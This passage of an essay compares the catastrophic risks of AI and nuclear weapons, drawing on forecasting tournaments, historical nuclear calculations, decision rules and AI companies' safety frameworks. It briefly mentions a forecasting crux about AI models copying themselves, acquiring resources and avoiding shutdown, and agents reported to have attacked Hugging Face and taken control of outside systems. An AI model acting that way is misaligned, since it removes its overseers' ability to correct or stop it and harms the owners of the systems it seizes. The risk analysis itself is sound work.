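The error about AI progress could still affect the ranking. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, which it defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as much, would arrive by 2070. Under this assumption, the 78 superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. The experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

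FRI didn't ask the same question about catastrophe. But the superforecasters' figure for an AI catastrophe would only have to rise from 2.13% to a little over 4% to exceed their nuclear figure, and their extinction figure rose more than fourfold. A superforecaster who now expects such AI much sooner might therefore rank AI first at both thresholds, although faster progress in AI could also raise the chance of nuclear war.

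### A second set of nuclear forecasts

In FRI's 2024 study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Participants thought a clash between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but the experts spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries, including those between India and Pakistan and between China and the United States. They also believed that six practical policies, including a crisis communications network, would together halve the risk.

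The superforecasters' 1% in the 2024 study is hard to reconcile with their forecasts in the tournament. The tournament asked about a disaster killing a tenth of humanity, about 80 times the 10 million deaths in the 2024 study, so its event should be much less likely. Yet linear interpolation between the superforecasters' tournament figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about a 1.5% chance of the bigger disaster by 2045. The two groups weren't made up of all the same people, and the world had changed in the meantime, but superforecasters as a group don't seem to have a settled view of nuclear risk. The experts' two answers are more consistent, at about 2.8% for the bigger disaster and 5% for the smaller.

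The wording of a question can have a far bigger effect than this. A comment under FRI's announcement discusses a survey of the public in which asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the wording probably affected tournament participants less, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on participants could be much smaller and still be large.

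### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament's participants had four months to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much. When FRI first published the results in July 2023, some readers blamed the participants. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. FRI already had some evidence on this, because in April and May 2023 it had held a longer discussion with 22 people that covered only AI. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and the other 11 were experts worried about AI. FRI found the experts through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

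Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. They read, forecast, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) found that each side could explain the other's arguments well. But the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

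The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. To find good ones, FRI asked each person how likely an event was by 2030 and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if that event happened. Both answers matter because an event that would change someone's mind completely is no use as a crux if that person is sure it won't happen.

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would, on average, narrow their disagreement more than learning the answer to any other question in the study.

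| Median participant | Chance of METR finding this | Risk estimate if it does | Risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Worried | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the result would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides. A positive result would make the typical sceptic ten times as worried but still leave the two sides 24 percentage points apart. Most of the expected narrowing comes from a negative result, which would reassure the worried group a little.

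Some worried participants would even find a positive result reassuring, because it would mean testers had caught the danger in time. The incidents of summer 2026 don't settle the question. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took control of outside systems, but nobody has shown that they could have avoided being switched off.

Other events would move one side much more than the other. The sceptics' estimate would rise to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, and it would also rise if a panel of superforecasters came to expect a technology that could wipe out humanity. The worried group's estimate would fall from 25% to 2% if experts they trusted agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, but the typical sceptic's estimate would not change. A declared war lasting at least a year between two major powers would raise the worried group's estimate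 of *AI* risk to 40%.

Answers on several popular topics would do little to resolve the disagreement. The median person on each side wouldn't change their estimate at all if American economic growth averaged 4% a year, if the government required tests before companies released AI models, or if AI became a party-political issue.

Even with open minds, the sceptics couldn't have expected to move far. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think it more than 10% likely that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. So while the two sides remain this far apart, they can't both expect the same question to settle the matter unless they disagree strongly about what the answer will be.

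The two sides agreed more than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. They disagreed mainly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

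Many of the sceptics didn't find their own numbers comforting either. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Ord, Hubinger and Kennedy

Some of the best-known figures come from individuals. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. His estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, whereas the tournament's superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. In a summary of the AI forecasts, Hadshar claims that Ord and the superforecasters agree about the ratio between these risks, but the figures in the summary show that they don't.

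Some of this difference comes from definitions. Ord, like Carlsmith, estimated the risk that humanity would lose its long-term potential, not the risk of mass deaths. A nuclear war that killed three billion people would not count if civilisation eventually recovered, so his ranking is little help in judging which danger is more likely to kill a billion people.

In 2026, Evan Hubinger gave more than a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, much higher than the 1.1% by 2050 that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. He may know more than they did, because he has seen four more years of progress and works at a company whose unreleased models outsiders can't examine. But people who think AI may kill everyone are also more likely to make a career of preventing it, so his estimate may partly reflect the views that led him to the job. He gave no matching figure for nuclear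 war, so his estimate alone can't show which danger he thinks is greater.

John F. Kennedy made a similar judgement about nuclear weapons. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, he put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one out of three and even". Few people have been better placed to estimate such a risk, but historians still can't say whether he was right.

### Should anyone use these numbers?

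Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that these estimates rest only on personal judgement. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody agrees on what would be similar enough to count instead. Astronomers can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth because they know the laws that govern its path, but no accepted theory connects an AI system's design to human extinction.

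People can trust a forecaster's judgement when it has a good record, such as when it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Small probabilities are much harder to check. To show that events someone calls 1% likely are really much rarer than that, we would need about 300 independent forecasts of the same kind, none of which came true. We can't get 300 independent forecasts of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of who gets asked. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

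FRI tried to get round the scoring problem for its questions beyond 2030 by asking participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarding those who came closest. The best fifth at this gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among experts, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% overall and 0.24% for the best fifth, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters beat experts at the task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. There is also only limited evidence that people who are better at predicting others' opinions are better at predicting events.

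A common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that policy decisions imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and reliably prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below one in 10,000. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people find it harder to discuss their disagreements about policy without a set of probabilities to start from.

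This reply is right, but the government still needs to know which side of a threshold the risk is on. The tournament's estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, 2.13% and 12%, are both far above one in 10,000, so the rule would be worth having whichever group was right. A measure that cost $500 billion would be worth it only if the risk were above 5%. That decision would depend on which group the government believed, and the 2025 accuracy check gives it no basis for choosing between them.

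Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point, since they favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They also object that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a probability that reasonable people can reject. The argument about implicit numbers doesn't answer this objection. But a state that does nothing also exposes people to a risk on the basis of a disputed probability, so the objection doesn't always justify waiting.

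### Nuclear forecasts have many of the same faults

Nuclear forecasters at least have a historical record to start from, but the tournament's teams disagreed about how to use it. Most started from a base rate of zero, because no nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted the 1945 bombings as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and some left them out because they happened during a world war. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Adjusting for near misses didn't help much, and another team called the process "very subjective".

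The theory of nuclear danger is also incomplete. Physicists can predict what a warhead would do to a city, and no comparable theory exists for AI. But there is no theory of when leaders decide to launch, and forecasters disagreed about whether even a global nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. Some forecasters suspected that arms control campaigners had written many of the frightening studies, though they couldn't tell whether the findings had led to the campaigning or the other way round.

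FRI saw less disagreement between experts and superforecasters about nuclear risk than about AI risk, which is true for catastrophe but barely true for extinction. The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was twice the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons and nearly six times theirs for AI. For extinction, the ratios were 7.4 for nuclear weapons and 7.9 for AI. Earlier estimates of the chance that nuclear war ends humanity, or does something comparably bad, run from 0.005% to 1.58%, so the highest is about 300 times the lowest. For AI they run from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, so the highest is 20,000 times the lowest.

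So Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to forecasts of nuclear extinction almost as much as to forecasts of extinction by AI. It applies less to forecasts of a nuclear war that kills millions, because the weapons exist and their direct effects are known. It applies least to forecasts of a single nuclear attack. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in one event by 2030. That is about 0.5% a year, close to the lower estimates from the record since 1945.

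That question will have an answer soon, but the answer probably won't show which group to trust. The superforecasters put the probability at 4%, and the median among four nuclear experts was 4.5%. If no such attack happens, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability only about 1.005 times as high as the experts did (0.96 ÷ 0.955).

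## How should worst-case assumptions be treated?

Since forecasts can't settle which danger is greater, people often argue from the worst case instead, in three ways. Some treat it as a forecast of what will happen. Engineers and testers use it as a bound, assuming the worst to find out whether a design or safeguard would survive it. Others treat it as a reason to act, because they think an outcome that bad justifies expensive measures even if nobody knows how likely it is.

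An engineer may design a bridge to hold heavy lorries in every lane during a gale without expecting that to happen. A newspaper that reported this scenario as a prediction would be wrong, even if it copied every number correctly. To justify closing the bridge on windy days, a council would need a further argument about how likely a collapse is and what harm the closure would do.

Treating the worst case as a forecast is an error, because somebody picked the scenario for being extreme. The estimate that more than 5 billion people would starve after a nuclear war, for example, comes from the largest of six modelled wars and assumes that countries stop trading food. It can be reasonable to use a worst case as a bound, but anyone who does so has to show that they haven't left out something worse. It can also be reasonable to use one as a reason to act, but that requires showing that the action's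 benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including its own risks.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how two physicists talked past each other in 1939 about what it meant to be conservative. Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi was being cautious about what to believe, and Szilard about what to do. Ord says that AI researchers and safety experts had the same misunderstanding at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. The researchers thought it was conservative to assume that AI would not progress faster than expected, while the safety experts thought it was conservative to assume that it would.

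### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer's group of American physicists was studying whether an atomic bomb could set off a larger fusion explosion. Edward Teller noticed that the heat would be greater than anything seen on earth and might start fusion in the surrounding air or water. If each reaction caused others, the fire could spread around the world. According to Ord, further calculations satisfied the group that this couldn't happen. It had looked possible only because Teller had used very pessimistic assumptions.

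The best-known version of the argument is Los Alamos report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first atomic test, Trinity. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that the physicists' reasoning before the test was probably similar, though it isn't clear whether it was exactly the same.

The argument is about an energy balance, a bit like the one that decides whether a damp log keeps burning. Air is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough they can fuse, and the energy released heats the nuclei around them, which makes more fusion likely. But in air that hot, the electrons have come loose from their atoms, and they give off radiation whenever they swerve past a nucleus. Most of this radiation escapes, because air is transparent to it. The burning can spread only if fusion adds energy faster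 than radiation carries it away, so the three physicists calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

The safety factor is the ratio of energy losses to energy gains, and the reaction dies out if it is above 1. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the gains. They assumed that nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most violent reaction they thought at all common. Even so, losses were far greater than gains at lower temperatures. But the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees it was only about 1.6.

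That margin is thin when the whole planet is at stake, but a second calculation was much more reassuring. The fast particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres in air, so a fireball with a smaller radius would lose its energy to the cold air outside. Heating a ball of air of that radius to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air, and the physicists thought at most 1% would. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of more than 100 million.

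"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) did not claim certainty. It ends by calling for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations." In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore laboratory, ruled out ignition of the atmosphere or oceans. They also calculated that for the oceans to ignite, they would need 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they have, and someone would then have to set off a bomb of 20 million megatons. Presenting a bound this way helps readers see how wrong the assumptions would have to be.

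### "Three in a million"

The three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere that popular accounts often cite comes from a 1959 magazine article by Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the bomb project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance were more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was "slightly less". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also describes the figure as a condition for going ahead. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller and doesn't match Buck's wording.

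Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the figure. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. LA-602 gives no probability either. Its safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies, and converting it to a probability would require estimating how wrong the assumptions might be.

Compton's reported remarks are hard to reconcile. He told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, this rules out any risk, but his reported limit of three in a million allows some. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations.

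### How Castle Bravo went wrong

Bethe was right about the physics, as far as anyone knows. Ord doubts that the scientists of the 1940s should have been so confident, and his main evidence is the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Restricted Data gives the maximum prediction as 6 megatons, and Ord puts the expected yield at 5. According to Ord, the designers had ignored lithium-7, which contributed more energy than the lithium isotope they had counted on. Fallout came down on inhabited islands more than 100 miles away.

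Ord thinks the chance of a major mistake in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%. American weapons scientists later made a major mistake in a somewhat similar calculation, though they had spent longer on it and knew more about fusion.

The comparison is fair to the scientists but overlooks a difference between the two calculations. Castle Bravo's designers left out a reaction because they believed it wouldn't matter, whereas LA-602 exaggerated the reactions that might matter. An error as large as Bravo's could still have undone part of LA-602's argument. If the gains from fusion had been 2.5 times as large as the physicists assumed, the safety factor would have dropped from 1.6 to 0.64, low enough for the reaction to spread. But the bomb still could not have heated nearly enough air to start it.

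Worst-case tests of AI rarely have such a margin. Testers can turn off a model's safety filters, give it extra tools and let experts work with it, which gives a rough upper limit on what today's users could do. Someone may later find a better way to use the same model, and nobody can calculate how much more the model could then do. Ord suggests two checks that the atomic scientists could have used, and AI companies could use them too. One team would look for the strongest arguments against going ahead with the nuclear test, and another would study the problem independently to see whether it found the same reasons for thinking the test safe.

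### Three rules and one table

Even a reliable bound isn't enough for a government to decide what to do. Suppose a government doesn't know whether a technology is dangerous, and can let it develop freely, require safeguards, or stop it. The payoffs below are in invented units, with benefits positive and harms negative.

| Option | Not dangerous | Dangerous | Worst outcome | Expected value if the chance of danger is 1% | Expected value if it is 10% |
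|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 89 | −10 |
| Require safeguards | 80 | −200 | −200 | 77.2 | 52 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected-value rule weights each payoff by its probability. Under this rule, carrying on is best if the chance of danger is below about 2.4%, stopping is best if it is above about 28.6%, and safeguards are best in between. The government therefore needs at least a rough estimate of that chance.

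Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. Here that means stopping, even if the chance of danger were one in a billion or the benefits of carrying on were a thousand times larger.

Precaution covers a family of rules, and the stricter ones behave much like maximin. Under a moderate version, a government that has credible evidence of grave harm should take proportionate steps to reduce the danger without waiting for proof. If "proportionate" means giving up no more than a quarter of the benefits, the government would choose safeguards, which sacrifice 20 of the 100 units. It doesn't need an exact probability, but somebody has to decide what is credible and what is proportionate. Governments face the same judgement in the evidence dilemma, when they must decide before the evidence is in.

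### When maximin makes sense

Most people don't live by maximin, or they would never cross a road. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended it for a limited set of cases. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and added a fourth:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
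- The other options could lead to outcomes they find unacceptable.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

AI and nuclear weapons both partly meet the first condition, because nobody has reliable probabilities for extinction by AI or for an all-out nuclear war. But the record since 1945 puts a rough upper limit on the chance of a single nuclear attack, so the case for ignoring probabilities is weaker for that risk.

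The second condition is the hardest for AI to meet. A healthy person in a rich country may be content without better AI, but someone with a disease AI might help cure could care a great deal about getting it. A delay of a few years would give up fewer of these gains than a permanent ban, so it comes closer to meeting the condition. The main gain governments claim from nuclear weapons is deterrence, and people who think it has prevented a third world war do not consider that a minor benefit.

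Both dangers meet the third condition, since continuing on the current course could end in mass death. But the option chosen under maximin must also have a tolerable worst outcome. A country that unilaterally gave up its nuclear weapons might face a rival that still had them, and one that unilaterally stopped developing AI might face a rival with much better AI. Maximin therefore supports agreements between rivals more strongly than unilateral action.

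A war that killed hundreds of millions of people is a realistic outcome, because there are thousands of working warheads. Nuclear winter is also realistic enough to plan for, despite the dispute about soot. So is a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help, because models can already supply much of the knowledge, though nobody has shown that they can get a novice through the laboratory work. Extinction by an AI far more capable than today's is harder to classify. Evan Hubinger would presumably call it realistic, while Eric Xing calls arguments about such risks "handwaving". They disagree about whether extinction meets Gardiner's condition, and the condition itself doesn't settle that.

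### Precautions can have worst cases too

The condition about realism is also a reply to an objection that the philosopher Neil Manson raised in 2002 to rules that require a precaution whenever catastrophe is merely possible. He pointed out that the precaution might possibly lead to catastrophe too, so people could use the same reasoning against it. In his example, nobody can prove that a treaty to limit greenhouse gases won't cause a worldwide depression that brings to power dictators who start a nuclear war.

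Under maximin, people can change which option is chosen by imagining worse outcomes for the others, without producing any new evidence. Suppose a critic of stopping says that AI might have found the cure for a plague that will otherwise kill billions, and changes the worst outcome of stopping in the table from 0 to −1,500. Safeguards then become the maximin choice. If someone else imagines that the safeguards would let a dictator monopolise AI, and gives that a value of −2,000, the maximin choice becomes carrying on.

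Gardiner's fourth condition excludes scenarios that nothing supports. Manson could answer that calling an outcome "realistic" just means that it isn't too improbable, so the condition relies on the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid. That seems right, but the condition is still usable, because people can often tell a credible danger from a fanciful one without being able to say whether its chance is 1% or 10%. The condition also requires advocates of a pause on AI to consider realistic dangers of pausing, such as a rival that ignores the agreement, rather than dismiss them all as excuses.

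### Tiny probabilities and enormous harms

Expected value has a different weakness, which is that a large enough possible harm outweighs everything else at almost any probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in his 2009 story *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can name a reward so large that, by expected value, handing over the wallet looks like the better choice.

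Arguments about extinction can work the same way. Someone might count the 10 quadrillion (10^16) people who could live in the future as well as those alive today. Even if the chance that some policy causes extinction is one in a trillion, the expected loss is then 10,000 lives. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion, but the smaller chance would reduce the expected loss to 10 lives. The same calculation applies to extinction by nuclear war.

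One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. But a thousand separate risks of one in a million add up to about one in a thousand, so people have to combine related risks before deciding which to ignore. Any limit is also arbitrary.

This objection only affects people who say that AI deserves priority *however small* the chance of disaster. Hubinger puts that chance at more than 10%. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for AI causing extinction before 2100 is not tiny by the standards of safety engineering, such as the one-in-a-million limit for warhead accidents. Their estimate may be wrong, but doubts about the evidence for it don't show that a 0.38% risk is too small to matter.

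### Sunstein on AI

Economists call a situation in which no probabilities are available Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2023), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that such uncertainty is real and may apply to AI. Although he understands the temptation to follow maximin and eliminate the worst case, he sees serious problems with doing so if it would impose high costs and risks, remove large benefits or possible "miracles", or create uncertain dangers of its own.

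These are good objections to a permanent ban on advanced AI, but they are weaker against light measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents, which would hardly threaten a medical miracle. Supporters of a pause can also reply that a five-year pause would only delay the miracle, whereas people killed in a catastrophe would never benefit from it. That reply is weaker for people who would die during those five years waiting for the miracle. Sunstein's worry about uncertain dangers resembles Manson's objection, and Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic seems the best answer to both.

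Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that, for frontier AI, analysts can't even list all the events to which they would like to assign probabilities. This is also a problem for maximin, though they don't discuss it in those terms. To find the option with the least bad worst outcome, a government has to know the worst outcome of each option. If its list of outcomes is incomplete, it may pick the wrong option while believing that it has been as cautious as possible.

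### What "cannot rule out" means

AI companies now make safety decisions based on worst cases. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a model that could browse the web and use other software, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology. Under OpenAI's rules, that level means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and chose the classification as a precaution.

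When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, it means that its evidence is too weak to show that the model lacks the ability, not that the model probably has it. Suppose a developer rules out an ability only when it is at least 95% sure that the model lacks it. It would then say "cannot rule out" whether the chance that the model has the ability is 6% or 90%.

A company's statement that it cannot rule out that its model is dangerous is still evidence of danger, but its strength depends on how often the company would say the same about a harmless model. If the company would always say this about a dangerous model and 60% of the time about a harmless one, the statement should raise a 50% estimate of danger only to about 63%. Companies with weak tests will make the statement more often because they can rule out very little.

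The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from about the same time, found no clear benefit to novices. That result is compatible with the "High" rating, because OpenAI had not predicted that novices would succeed. The question is whether the benefits of the extra safeguards outweighed their drawbacks, such as filters blocking legitimate biology work.

OpenAI used similar words in August 2026 about "Critical", the level above High. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, would reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, according to Axios, it named Astra as its first model to cross the Critical threshold. When a developer cannot rule out a danger, later evidence may strengthen the case for it, as with Astra, or point mildly against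 it, as with the biology trial.

How much outsiders can learn from the phrase also depends on the threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Outsiders can't tell what a company has failed to rule out unless the company can say exactly what would count as severe harm.

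Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the maximum risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity, and to specify which safeguards would keep the risk below that limit at each danger level. They also want companies to commit to pausing if the safeguards aren't ready. A company could also state what evidence would let it lower a model's rating. Otherwise, as models improve, they might all end up in the highest category, and the company could no longer use the ratings to tell which models need the most protection.

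### Keeping the story apart from the odds

Stelling and colleagues gave most companies scores close to zero on their plans for finding risks not yet identified. *Dark Speculation* offers a method for finding such risks. It starts from a yearly exercise in which the US government asks insurers what a terrorist attack would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named corner in Atlanta and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres northeast. No such attack has happened, but the insurers estimate the property damage, the business interruption and the claims from injured workers.

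Carpenter and colleagues propose something similar for AI. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurance firm, writes a detailed scenario of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimates how likely the catastrophe is within a given period and how much damage it would do. The underwriters also take account of real incidents as they occur. The agency combines their estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and then writes another scenario.

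The separation matters because detail makes a story more convincing but less likely, so someone who has spent weeks making a plot believable is a poor judge of its probability. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist asks an AI for a toxic substance that is cheap to make, gets into a laboratory, produces five vials and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride. Each added detail helps an underwriter estimate the damage, but it is also one more thing that has to happen.

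The underwriters can calculate an expected loss by multiplying their estimates of an event's frequency and its death toll. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they expect an attack like the one on the subway once in 500 years, with 1,000 deaths, and an AI-assisted pandemic once in 100,000 years, with 100 million deaths. The expected toll is 2 deaths a year from the attack and 1,000 a year from the pandemic. If they have overestimated the pandemic's frequency tenfold, its expected toll falls to 100 a year. The same error in the attack's frequency would change the total by less than 2 deaths a year. The total therefore depends mostly on their estimate of the pandemic's frequency, which is the number they know least about.

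The method has a serious limit. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise mainly estimate losses, so the exercise doesn't show that underwriters can judge the probability of unprecedented events. They would face the same lack of feedback as the forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Scenarios may also overlap, so adding them could count some deaths twice. And many disasters will remain unimagined however many rounds the agency completes, just as the designers of Castle Bravo did not foresee how large its explosion would be.

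The method is still better than arguing directly from a frightening story. Carpenter and colleagues expect it to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because each scenario needs a probability before it can be added to the total. The method would also suit nuclear war, where planners have many scenarios but few agreed probabilities.

### Comparing like with like

Many comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons use the worst case for only one of them. Bill Gates's remark that AI makes nuclear weapons "look like nothing" is an example, since the largest nuclear war in the Rutgers-led study leaves far more people without food than the billion he thinks AI could kill. People who reply that AI has killed few people while nuclear weapons could end civilisation make the reverse mistake by comparing AI's record with the worst that nuclear weapons might do.

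A consistent comparison sets worst case against worst case, or likely case against likely case, over the same period. Comparing likely cases is not very informative, because two dangers can both have a harmless likely case and still differ enormously in how bad their unlikely cases are. If the risk of nuclear use is about 1% a year, there is about a 90% chance that nobody uses a nuclear weapon in the next decade. According to most forecasts, AI will probably not kill a tenth of humanity in that time either.

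"Worst case" is also vague without a limit on how improbable an outcome can be and still count. One solution is to compare equally probable outcomes, such as the harm that each technology has a one in 100 chance of exceeding within ten years. The estimates would be rough, but this would avoid comparing a one in ten outcome for one technology with a one in a million outcome for the other.

Both estimates also have to meet the same standard of evidence. If the nuclear estimate includes a famine that depends on soot rising and trade stopping, the AI estimate can include a pandemic that depends on a new virus spreading as its makers hope. If the AI estimate has to exclude every step that nobody has demonstrated, the nuclear estimate has to exclude the famine, which lowers the toll of the largest modelled war from more than 5 billion deaths to about 360 million direct deaths. Someone who assumes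 that every filter on an AI model fails should also assume that nuclear safeguards fail, so that an early-warning system falsely reports incoming missiles and the officer on duty believes it.
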